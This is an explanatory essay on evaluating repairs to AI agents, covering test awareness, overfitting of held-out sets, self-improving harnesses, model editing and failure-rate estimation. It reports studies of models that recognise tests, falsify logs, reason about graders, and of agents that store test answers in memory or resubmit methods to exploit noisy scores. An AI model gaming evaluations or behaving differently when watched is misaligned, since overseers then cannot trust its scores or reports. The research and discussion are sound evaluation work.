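Training a model on scenarios close to the tests may make it more aware that it is being tested. Anthropic suspects this happened with Sonnet 4.5, because its safety training covered behaviour similar to what the tests measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this could happen if a developer generates the training scenarios and the tests in the same way, since the model can learn what they have in common.

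Test awareness also makes the run of perfect blackmail scores less impressive. In the system card for Haiku 4.5, the first model in that run, Anthropic chose not to report full results for the honeypots because the model had often said it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

An evaluator can't tell whether a model's motives have improved by checking whether it mentions a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, study how often models reason about who might be grading or monitoring them. In a test where a model can falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of runs in a late training version of o3 to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have acquired better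 motives or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI is still working on ways to distinguish these explanations.

Redwood Research reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This error can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a reward, so the absence of any mention of testing in that reasoning is less informative.

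Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. In another of OpenAI's tests, a model learns that a high score will stop its developers from deploying it. From the late training version of o3 to the released model, the share of runs with reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by assuming that awareness always makes a model look safer.

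Kutasov and colleagues' advice training has an advantage here because its conversations look much less like the honeypots. But Kutasov and colleagues don't report how the advice-trained Sonnet 4 behaves when its awareness of being tested is suppressed. Suppressing that awareness in both this model and one trained on near-copies of the honeypots would show whether the advice produced a repair that depends less on recognising the test.

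## How repeated use makes a held-out set uninformative

Kutasov and colleagues compared training sets by their honeypot scores and kept working on the ones that scored well. Each such choice makes the next honeypot score a little less trustworthy, because the winning training set may owe part of its lead to luck on those particular scenarios. *Adaptive overfitting* is the loss of a test set's value when people or programs repeatedly make choices based on its scores, and it can happen even if nobody reads the test cases.

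Suppose a developer has 100 candidate repairs for an agent, but none has any effect, so the agent recovers from half of all failures with or without them. The developer scores each candidate once on the same 20 held-out failures. Most will score about 50%, but the best score will be about 77% on average, and there is an 88% chance that at least one candidate reaches 75%. If the developer then tests the winner on 20 fresh failures, its score will probably drop to about 50%.

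Much more can leak when each choice builds on earlier scores than when someone chooses only once. Suppose the 20 cases are yes/no questions, such as whether a particular patch is correct. Someone submits 100 lists of coin-flip answers and learns only how many answers on each list were right. They discard every list with 10 or fewer right answers, which leaves about 41 lists that are each right about 61% of the time. They then make a new list from the majority answer to each question among the remaining lists. The new list will get about 92% of the 20 questions right, but only about half of any new questions.

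Blum and Hardt (2015) used an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* to test the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. An agent working honestly, without flipping coins, can collect lucky matches in much the same way if it keeps every change that raises its score and builds the next change on top.

A developer who fixes all the candidates in advance can offset repeated use of a held-out set by adding relatively few cases. By a standard bound, the probability that any of *k* scores on *n* cases is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). The developer therefore needs about 740 cases for one candidate, 1,660 for 100 and 2,580 for 10,000 to be 95% sure that every score is within five percentage points of the truth. The bound no longer holds if later candidates depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt observe that the error on an ordinary leaderboard can then grow with the square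 root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions can mean ten times the error.

### Giving away less with each answer

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a *reusable holdout*, a held-out set that developers can reach only through a program. Their main version, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The developer does whatever they like with a training set, then asks Thresholdout to check a measurement, such as a patched agent's success rate.
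2. Thresholdout takes the same measurement on the held-out set.
3. If the two results are close, it confirms this and reveals nothing else.
4. If they are far apart, the developer has overfitted the training set. Thresholdout then returns an estimate blurred with random noise, which hides the influence of individual cases.

The number of questions Thresholdout can answer accurately grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases *n*, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than *n*². The proof assumes that the cases are drawn independently from one population and that each measurement lies between 0 and 1.

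Dwork and colleagues also give a counting argument for short answers. If all the answers so far add up to *k* bits, the developer could have seen at most 2ᵏ different histories, which limits the number of candidates they might try next. Ten yes/no answers allow 1,024 histories. Ten exact scores out of 20 allow about 17 trillion, so far more candidates are possible, any of which could fit the held-out cases by luck.

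Thresholdout assumes that the visible and hidden cases come from a single population. A same-mechanism suite can meet this assumption if one generator produces both. A novel-failure set violates it because the evaluator deliberately chooses different mechanisms. A repair that hasn't overfit may still score well on familiar failures and badly on novel ones, and Thresholdout would treat the difference as overfitting.

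Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is for competitions, where the organisers mainly need to know the best score so far:

1. The organisers choose a step size, say five percentage points.
2. When a submission arrives, they compare its score on the hidden cases with the best score on display.
3. If the new score is better by more than one step, they display it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise they display the old best score again.

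If the display shows 50%, a submission that scores 53% leaves it unchanged. One that scores 57% raises it to 55%, and a later score of 59% has no effect. With five-point steps, the display can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions people make, so they can learn little from it.

The Ladder guarantees that the displayed score is within roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true score of the best submission so far, for *k* submissions and *n* cases. The guarantee holds however competitors choose their submissions, but it assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population. Because the Ladder does not score every submission, it avoids a known limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than *n*² adaptively chosen questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness, which improves the worst-case error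 from about 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

A competitor with several accounts can learn from several leaderboard displays. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same should apply to a team of AI agents that search in parallel and each receive their own feedback.

These guarantees are far too weak for most repair suites. With 100 submissions and five-point steps, Blum and Hardt's theorem requires about 40,000 cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the displayed score is within 10 points of the true score. It guarantees nothing useful for a suite of 200 cases. Hiding small differences is still sensible, because on a suite of that size they are mostly noise.

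### Public benchmarks held up better than feared

In practice, overfitting has often been much milder than in these worst cases. Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on the real submissions to a photo-rating competition on the contest site Kaggle, and found little overfitting even with Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores across 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

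Also in 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the old set. But the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had only been fitting the old images, the later gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

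This may not carry over to automated repair. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, while a repair suite may have 20 cases. Human researchers also tend to submit similar models that make similar mistakes, so a thousand submissions may offer far fewer chances to score well by luck than a thousand unrelated ones would. An agent can try hundreds of very different changes in a weekend. It can also write anything into its instructions or memory, including the answers to particular questions. These differences make overfitting more likely, but only experiments can show how much occurs.

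### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Several experiments from 2026 let an agent improve its own harness while the underlying model stays fixed. In each round, a model reads the agent's recent runs and proposes a change, and a rule called a *gate* determines whether to keep it. The simplest gate accepts any change that raises the score on a validation set.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports a stress test of this simple gate. The agent answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each round changed either the agent's memory or the way it selected articles. The same 20 examples provided both the feedback for proposing changes and the scores for accepting them. Over five runs, the average score on those examples rose by as much as 24.44 points. On 100 separate test questions, the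 agent scored 5.06 points above its starting level after one round, but 2.15 points below it by round 10.

The 24.44 points include memorisation by an agent that had read the cases. In one accepted change, the agent stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album, its correct answer, and an instruction to reuse that answer if the identical question came up again. The question did come up again, and the score rose. The experiment therefore can't show how much would have leaked through the scores alone.

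Gao and colleagues ran their main experiment under less extreme conditions. In each of 30 rounds, they tested a change on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200, and they used a further 300 tasks only to measure the results. Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 45.59% of the changes that the simple gate accepted didn't improve the test score.

One change told a programming agent to stop once its program passed the first example in the problem, instead of stopping at the first program that could be read. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same, and the average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%. On the 300 test problems, the average fell from 75.07% to 67.00%. In one test problem, the agent had to work out how many days off a year on Mars could contain, and it wrote a program that passed the first example but failed the second. A small validation sample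 can make a harmful change look helpful the first time anyone uses it, and reuse adds to this risk.

Gao and colleagues propose a stricter gate called TRUST, which compares the old and new harness task by task and accepts the new one only when enough evidence has accumulated. Tasks used in earlier rounds must show a larger gain to count as evidence. All rounds share one error budget, so a long search can't keep taking the same risk of error in every round. Only 2.78% of the changes that TRUST accepted failed to improve the test score.

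However, TRUST also rejected most good changes. It accepted about 14% of the proposals that would have improved the test score, while the simple gate accepted 51%. The final results were closer than the error rates would lead one to expect, with an average gain of 24.84 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the simple gate. Gao and colleagues had planted obvious weaknesses in the original harness, and fixing those produced gains large enough to outweigh many later mistakes. A harness without such weaknesses might show a bigger difference between the gates, or no gain at all under a strict one.

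TRUST performed better in experiments than its formal guarantee requires. With the main experiment's settings, the guarantee is that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes will lower the true score by 10 points or more. The proof assumes that reuse inflates a bad change's apparent advantage by no more than a chosen limit, here two percentage points. Gao and colleagues don't offer a way to set this limit on adaptive overfitting from data, and the stress test suggests that a safe limit could be hard to guess when an agent can store answers.

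### When the gate uses the held-out set

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each benchmark into two groups of tasks. When the agent proposes changes, it sees its failures on the "held-in" tasks but never sees the "held-out" ones. A change passes the gate if it raises the number of successes in at least one group and lowers it in neither. The gate therefore rejects a change that gains ten successes in one group and loses one in the other.

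This rule is better than looking only at the tasks that prompted the change, but it still often accepts useless changes by chance. If a useless change is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it, the rule would accept it about one time in four. Given four independent useless changes, it would accept at least one about 68% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues report that the final harness scored higher than the original on the held-out tasks for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. However, the gate had kept or rejected changes based on scores on those same tasks, so by the end they were a validation set. The gate rejected any change that lowered the held-out score, which made some apparent improvement likely even if the harness had not really improved.

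The size of the gains helps separate the stronger results from the weaker ones. On AppWorld, where agents work with several apps, GLM-5 rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out tasks, a gain far too large to attribute to a few lucky selections. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model rose from 48.5% to 50.0% on 33 tasks with two attempts each, a difference of one attempt out of 66.

### Unseen tasks and unseen benchmarks

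An agent can also fit features shared across a whole benchmark, such as its format or the kinds of answer its grader tends to score highly. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested for this in September. They improved a harness on 120 legal tasks, then ran it unchanged on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three benchmarks of other office work. RRSI is their method for improving a harness with less risk of overfitting, by analogy with *regularisation*, the machine-learning practice of penalising complicated models.

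The method allows fewer changes per proposal as the search goes on, which makes it easier to tell which change had an effect. The agent keeps a record of every idea it has tested so that it doesn't retest failed ideas on the same tasks. If progress stalls, it has to try changing parts of the harness it hasn't yet touched.

The remaining rules restrict what it can keep. Before a proposal is scored, a second model rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. Xia and colleagues also run the original harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varies by chance, and use this to decide how far below the best score a candidate may fall. A change that makes the agent use more text must also raise the score, and the agent is told to delete parts that no longer help.

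| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | Unseen legal tasks | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Search without the restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI without the rules for proposing | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 |
| RRSI without the rules for keeping | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The unrestricted search did best on the tasks used during the search but barely improved performance on the other benchmarks. Two of the four earlier search methods that Xia and colleagues ran for comparison scored below the original harness on those other benchmarks. Full RRSI gained less than the unrestricted search on the search tasks but much more on the other benchmarks.

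The middle column shows that reuse of particular tasks explains only part of this. The unrestricted search gained 3.4 points on the tasks it used and 2.0 on unseen tasks of the same kind, so much of its improvement extended to the rest of the legal benchmark, but not to other work. Holding out only the 40 legal tasks would have revealed almost no difference between the two searches. The columns aren't perfectly comparable because the legal scores were already near the maximum, and 40 tasks are too few to settle differences of about a point.

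More computing may also explain some of RRSI's gain over the original harness. RRSI's harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the original and 3.80 million for the unrestricted search. Extra computing can't explain why RRSI beat the unrestricted search, which used more tokens, but a comparison with the original at an equal token budget would be fairer.

In a separate search on command-line tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash, RRSI gained 14.1 points on the tasks used in the search and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Even with the restrictions, the gain on the search tasks is evidently not a good predictor of the gain on other tasks.

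### Development, validation and final test sets

Readers therefore cannot tell what a score means from the name "held-out" alone. They need to distinguish three uses of a test set, and the alignment study by Chen and colleagues has an example of each.

| Set | What people use it for | Example in the alignment study |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | Finding and improving repairs | The benchmarks whose scores the AI agents tried to raise |
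| Validation set | Choosing among candidate repairs | The hidden benchmark, which the researchers used to pick one of the leading methods |
| Final test set | Estimating how well the chosen repair works | New conversations with an AI auditor, which played no part in the choice |

The hidden benchmark was a proper test of the method that already led the agents' own ranking, because nobody had used it to select that method. Chen and colleagues then used the benchmark to choose the best of several leading methods to take forward, so they treat the auditor's conversations as the test of the chosen method.

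The researchers make a similar point about the agents' highest scores on the development benchmarks. Each was the best of about 150 noisy results, so it was biased upwards. Some agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting the same method unchanged, in the hope of a luckier score. This was one of the main kinds of cheating the researchers found in a review that excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs.

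### Keeping a set useful

An evaluator should log every query to a held-out set, including the version tested, who asked, what they learned and what they decided as a result. The log should include failed and abandoned candidates, because a score of 77% on 20 cases is weaker evidence if it was the best of 100 attempts than if it was the first. The evaluator can also use the log to spot repeat submissions of the same version and return the score already recorded.

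The next rule is to limit the feedback. During development, it is often enough to report whether a new version is clearly better than the current one. Exact scores reveal more about the held-out set, and results for individual cases reveal more still. An agent that can read the failed runs can store the answers. The safest policy for the final test is to run it once, after the last decision.

When someone studies a held-out failure in order to fix it, the evaluator should move it to the regression suite and replace it with a new case that has the same mechanism or, in a novel-failure set, another unseen mechanism. The evaluator should choose replacements without looking at how the current repair handles them, and for a while should run the old and new versions of the agent on both the original and updated held-out sets. Otherwise, a change in the set's difficulty will look like a change in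 the agent's performance.

Fresh cases are hard to obtain, so evaluators have to trade precision against bias from reuse. Suppose an evaluator has 200 cases and expects to make ten decisions. Using 20 new cases for each decision avoids reuse, but a success rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Using all 200 every time cuts the standard error to about 3.5 points but lets that bias build up. One compromise is to reuse most of the cases during development and keep an untouched batch for the end.

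Drawing new tasks each round prevents overfitting to old ones, but someone still has to check whether each change helps. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), each of five rounds drew 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, and the search never used the held-out tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness improved by about five points on the held-out tasks. But any new version that ran without crashing replaced the old one, without a check that it was better. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna kept shortening its own record of the conversation, mistook the resulting confusion for pointless repetition, and ended 9.23 points below where it began.

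In a later stage, Xu mixed 20 old tasks into each round to help retain earlier skills. The final change included a rule that made one type of task in the GAIA2 benchmark impossible, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. None of the old tasks in that round was of that type. A regression suite that rotates its cases to save money needs at least one case of each important task type in every round.

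Sometimes developers have to abandon a whole benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of its models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions or were otherwise faulty. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory, a sign that the tasks had been in their training data. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected this exposure rather than better programming.

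Exposure in training affects a benchmark in much the same way as adaptive overfitting, although the answers leaked through public code rather than through scores. A retired benchmark can still be useful for a narrower question. Xia and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified months later to compare two harnesses around the same model. The model's memory of the tasks was the same in both, so it can't easily account for the difference in results, although it could leave less room for either harness to help. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but Aggarwal and Hu's check flagged a larger share of tasks there than in Verified, so a replacement needs its own audit before anyone relies on it.

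## Reading the scores: damage done, mechanisms tested, mechanisms still unseen

An evaluator still has to interpret the scores from a final test set that nobody has tuned against. If a repair recovers 70% of held-out failures, that figure doesn't measure how many runs used to succeed and now fail.

Let *F* be the share of runs that fail without the repair and *S* the share that succeed. If the repair turns a fraction *c* of the failures into successes and a fraction *b* of the successes into failures, then

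change in success rate = cF − bS

The repair helps only if b/c is smaller than F/S. A system that rarely fails has few failures to fix and many successes that a repair could break, so the better the system already is, the smaller b/c must be.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) uses this formula to explain its results with simulated robot arms. The method, Backtrack, adds a small network that estimates the chance that a run will fail from the internal activity of the robot's policy. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the arm retraces its recent movements and the unchanged policy tries again. On one group of tasks, the policy π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time without Backtrack, so S/F was 124. Disrupting 1% of those successes would lower the success rate by 0.99 percentage points, while recovering every failure would raise it by only 0.8.

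The weaker policy, SmolVLA, succeeded on 61% of the longer tasks, which makes S/F about 1.6. If Backtrack recovered 30% of the policy's failures there, it could disrupt up to 19% of the policy's successes before lowering the overall success rate. The measured gain in success rate was 7.4 points. On the three groups of shorter tasks, where the policies were already good, the success rate fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three of the nine combinations of policy and task group.

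A net gain of 7.4 points can come from very different behaviour. Backtrack might have recovered 19% of SmolVLA's failures and disrupted nothing, or it might have recovered 30% of the failures and disrupted 7% of the successes. In the second case, about four of every hundred runs would change from success to failure. An evaluator should therefore run both versions on the same cases and report the gains and losses separately. Running the unrepaired version twice shows how many results change by chance.

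The threshold for stepping in affects both numbers. Landeg and Tambe checked their failure predictor on 2,772 recorded runs of π0.5, of which 135 had failed. At a threshold of 0.99, it flagged 80% of the failures (about 108 runs) and 2.0% of the successes (about 53). At 0.9, it flagged 96% of the failures (about 130) and 6.1% of the successes (about 161). The lower threshold catches 22 more failures but raises 108 more false alarms. A false alarm doesn't always ruin a run, since the arm may back up and still finish. At the lower threshold, short retreats of fixed length still raised π0.5's success rate, but longer, variable retreats lowered it by 1.9 points.

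### Measuring the damage

For ordinary code, pass-to-pass tests check for damage from a repair, but the repairer can usually see them. A fair measurement needs cases that worked before the repair and that the repairer hasn't seen. Researchers who repair neural networks and those who edit facts in language models have each settled on a set of such cases, under different names.

| What the set measures | Neural-network repair | Model editing |
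|---|---|---|
| Success on the cases used to make the repair | Repair set | Reliability: the edited question |
| Success on new, similar cases | Generalization set | Generalization: paraphrases of the question |
| Damage to unrelated behaviour | Drawdown set | Locality: questions about unrelated facts |

The second row corresponds to a same-mechanism suite. Nothing in the table corresponds to a novel-failure set.

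*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines *drawdown* as the accuracy a network loses on a drawdown set, which in one experiment consisted of clean handwritten digits. Before repair, the network read 96.5% of clean digits correctly but only 19.5% of digits obscured by artificial fog. The method looks for the smallest change to one layer that satisfies a stated requirement, in this case that 100 chosen digits keep their correct labels at every stage between clear and foggy. It guarantees success on that repair set. On 10,000 other foggy digits, accuracy rose to 65.5%, with a drawdown of 5.9 points. Repairing a different layer gave 62.4% accuracy on foggy digits and a drawdown of 2.4 points.

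Ordinary retraining on the same digits had no guarantee, and its results depended heavily on the settings. One choice of settings gave 57.2% on foggy digits and a drawdown of 31.4 points. Another gave 79.5% and 3.2 points, generalizing better than either provable repair. So a perfect score on the repair set, even a proven one, doesn't show how a repair compares with others on generalization or drawdown.

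Another experiment tested repairs to a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The generalization set contained 5,466 inputs that the network got wrong, and the drawdown set contained 5,466 that it got right. Retraining fixed 5,250 inputs in the generalization set but broke 650 in the drawdown set. The provable repair fixed 5,176 and broke none.

Retraining seems to come out 4,600 ahead because the two sets are the same size. In use, a working network gets far more inputs right than wrong. If it was right on 99% of them, the same rates of fixing and breaking would lower its accuracy by about 11 points. Balanced sets are a good way to measure *b* and *c*, as long as the formula then uses the real *F* and *S*.

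Percentages with different denominators are easy to misread. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repaired specific errors in an image classifier, such as mistaking one kind of object for another, by changing 472 of its weights. On held-out images, the repairs fixed an average of 74.7% of the targeted mistakes and broke 1.5% of the correct answers, which Ishimoto and colleagues call a reasonable trade-off. But each test set contained only 8 to 42 targeted mistakes, compared with roughly 9,000 correct answers.

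Their highest repair rate, 95.2%, is 20 mistakes fixed out of 21. The same repair broke 0.9%, or about 82 images. In the worst case, a repair fixed about 12 mistakes out of 13 and broke roughly 490 correct answers. These counts leave out any untargeted mistakes that the repairs also corrected, so overall accuracy may have fallen by less.

A repair like this could still be worth making if the targeted mistake is much more serious than the ones it introduces. Ishimoto and colleagues mention driving and medical imaging, where that is plausible. On these counts, each targeted mistake would have to be about four times as serious as a new one in the first example, and about 40 times as serious in the second.

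Requiring a repair to do no damage at all doesn't work well either. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes attempts to repair a network without breaking any correct answer in the training or test data. These attempts typically repaired one mistake or none. According to the report, damage on unknown data is also inherently hard to prevent, because a repairer can only work with known data. Developers therefore have to decide how much damage they will accept, preferably before they see the scores.

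### Model editing outside the laboratory

*Model editing* changes a small number of a language model's weights to replace one fact, such as when a company appoints a new chief executive. Methods scored about 96% on the standard tests of reliability, and for a while the problem looked nearly solved.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods under more realistic conditions. They collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions, picked those each model got wrong, and used the methods to insert the correct answers. When Llama 2 then answered the questions normally, it got an average of 38.5% right across the methods.

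Most of the difference came from how the older tests were run rather than from harder questions. Those tests use *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the correct answer so far at each step and has it predict the next word. A model that gets its first word wrong can therefore still score well on the rest. The tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly began "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The old test would have cut off everything after the date. For one method on Llama 3, the success rate was 100% with the cut-off and 20.2% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own.

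In practice, facts also change one after another. After 1,000 edits in a row, average reliability across the methods and three models was 9.3%, and average locality was 21.3%. The two scores should be read together because the methods failed in different ways. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate module, had perfect locality, as would a method that does nothing, but it answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly. The most reliable method, a form of retraining called FT-M, answered 53.1% of the edited questions correctly on Llama 2, but its locality was 7.2%.

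These models are now old, and a newer model or method may do better. The flaws in the tests would still inflate its scores.

Questions about unrelated facts can also miss damage close to the edit. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to give English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. When given the words "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the models again continued with "English". On one collection of such facts, nine methods applied to Llama 3 produced the new answer 96% to 98% of the time for the ordinary sentence and 67% to 77% of the time for the negated one. On another collection, the rate for negated sentences was only 4% to 8%, so the paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four collections is too strong for that one, at least on this test. An unedited model may also mishandle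 negation, so its answers are needed for comparison. Still, the negated sentence is a good test case because it looks like the edited one but should have a different answer.

Even the standard locality test can count errors a model made before an edit as damage from the edit, because it scores answers against a fixed key. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 on 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a widely used collection. Its answers agreed with the key on only about 33% of them. On the rest, a wrong answer after an edit is not evidence of damage.

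The scoring added further noise. On questions it knew, the model scored only 0.5% when its answers had to match the answer key exactly, because it rarely used the expected wording. A more lenient score that matched words or parts of words gave 40.6% on questions it knew and 37.6% on questions it didn't. Liu and colleagues recommend dropping the key and comparing the model's output before and after the edit. That is sensible for any repair, because damage is a change from what the system did before.

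### Count mechanisms, not trials

Suppose an agent recovers from all ten failures in a novel-failure set, and each has a different mechanism. If its true failure rate on such mechanisms is *p*, it will recover from all ten with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 26%. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on ten mechanisms therefore rules out only failure rates above about 26%.

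| Independent mechanisms tested | Highest plausible failure rate if none failed | If one failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

When nothing has failed, 3 divided by the number of mechanisms is a good approximation of the bound for all but the smallest sets. Running each of the ten mechanisms 30 times doesn't justify using the bottom row, because repeats of one mechanism add little to the effective sample size. The bound also assumes that the mechanisms are a random sample of those the agent will encounter. This assumption may fail if the evaluator chose the ten that came to mind most easily, since they may all be of a kind the developer would also think of easily.

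The data in *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) show how much the unit of counting matters. The monitor checks what an agent's tools return against rules learned from normal runs, such as "a price is always positive." If a result breaks a rule, the monitor adds a note listing other tools the agent could try. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested it on eight types of unfamiliar faults, based on real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the monitor's rules.

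With one model, the monitor detected 35 of 76 faults, or 46%. If we treat these as 76 independent trials, the standard error is about 6 points. But the monitor caught all 10 faults of one type and none of the 8 in which the tool's output was cut short. Its detection rates on the other six types ranged from 1 in 9 to 8 in 10. If we instead treat the eight types as the sample and average their rates, we get 44%, with a standard error of about 12 points and a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 74%. This wider interval is the better guide to how the monitor would do on a ninth type of fault.

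With small samples, a result can also reverse on held-out tasks. In another of Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests, a tool returned a value of the wrong type, such as text in place of a number. During development, one model completed 6 of 9 tasks without the monitor and 8 of 9 with it. On held-out tasks, the model completed 13 of 16 without the monitor and 11 of 16 with it. Across both sets, it completed 19 of 25 tasks with or without the monitor.

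The first result is weak evidence of a benefit. Even if only two of the nine tasks changed, and the monitor had no effect, both changes would be improvements a quarter of the time. The held-out drop is no better as evidence of harm. For a different fault, a missing field, completions on the held-out tasks rose from 12 to 14 out of 16, so the total for the two faults was 25 out of 32 both with and without the monitor. Panthi and Abdelfattah correctly report no net effect.

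The evidence was stronger on a benchmark called ToolMaze, where four models attempted the same 80 tasks with injected faults. Completions rose from 35 to 90 out of 320 runs, with 62 runs changing from failure to success and 7 from success to failure. With the 80 tasks rather than the 320 runs as the sample, the gain was 17.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 23.

A score that shows no damage needs to be read with the same care. On 114 pairs of runs without any injected fault, the monitor rescued five runs and harmed five, for a net effect of zero. Some or all of these changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. The interval for the net effect ran from −5.3 to +5.3 points, and the test would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 17 points.

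This uncertainty affects whether the monitor is worth installing. At the central estimates, it helps on tasks with a fault and has no effect on the others. At the pessimistic ends of both intervals, it gains 11.25 points on tasks with a fault and loses 5.26 on those without, so it would do net harm unless at least 32% of tasks had a fault. A developer whose tools fail 2% of the time needs a much larger test on fault-free tasks before relying on the estimate of zero loss.

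### Estimating how many failures will be new

A novel-failure set measures how well a repairer handles new mechanisms, but not how often they will occur. The failures already in the log give some information about that frequency.

The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will have a new mechanism is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once and *n* is the number of failures in the log. If 30 mechanisms appear exactly once in a log of 200 failures, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

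If we remove one failure at random from the log of 200, its mechanism will be absent from the other 199 only if that mechanism appeared only once in the whole log. This is true of 30 of the 200 failures, or 15%. The next failure to arrive is in nearly the same position as the one we removed, so the chance that its mechanism is new is also about 15%.

Alan Turing developed the method with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists now use it to estimate how much of a habitat's wildlife they have yet to record. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing. A fuzzer can run for a week without finding a flaw, leaving its user no obvious way to judge what the run achieved. Böhme treats each test input as an animal and the path it takes through the program as the animal's species. If, after a million inputs, 20 paths have each been taken by only one input,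 the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 in a million.

If no input has triggered an error so far, the estimate also gives an upper bound on the chance that the next one will. The first input to trigger an error would count as a new species, so an error can't be more likely than a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this bound as a measure of *residual risk* and adds that testers can extrapolate how far it would fall with further testing. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found that they were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

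Applying the method to a log of failures assumes that the frequencies of the mechanisms stay roughly the same and that future failures come from the same source as the logged ones. Böhme's bound holds only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, a log from English-speaking customers can't be used to estimate how many new failures will follow a launch in Japan. An attacker who deliberately looks for something new also breaks these assumptions.

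The failures should also be independent. If one outage fills the log with 50 copies of the same error, the evaluator should count them as one failure. The sample has to be fairly large because the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n, so the typical error is at most about 7 percentage points with 200 failures but could be as much as 22 with 20.

The estimate also depends on how finely the labels divide the mechanisms. It will be close to 100% if almost every failure has its own label, and close to zero if every failure is labelled "bad input". The novel-failure set has to use the same labels as the log, or the evaluator will combine a success rate for one kind of novelty with the frequency of another.

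Repairs also change the frequencies. Without them, an estimated 170 of the next 200 failures would have familiar mechanisms and 30 would have new ones. If repairs prevent 80% of the familiar failures and none of the new ones, 34 familiar failures and 30 new ones will remain. New mechanisms will then account for 47% of the failures users see, even though they cause no more failures than before. The developer should start a new log after a major repair instead of adding to the old one.

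The missing 15% is probably spread over many uncommon mechanisms, because a mechanism behind even 2% of failures would have had a 98% chance of appearing at least once in a log of 200. This spread is another reason to build a novel-failure set from many mechanisms, with a case or two of each. The estimate doesn't identify the missing mechanisms.

### A worked scorecard

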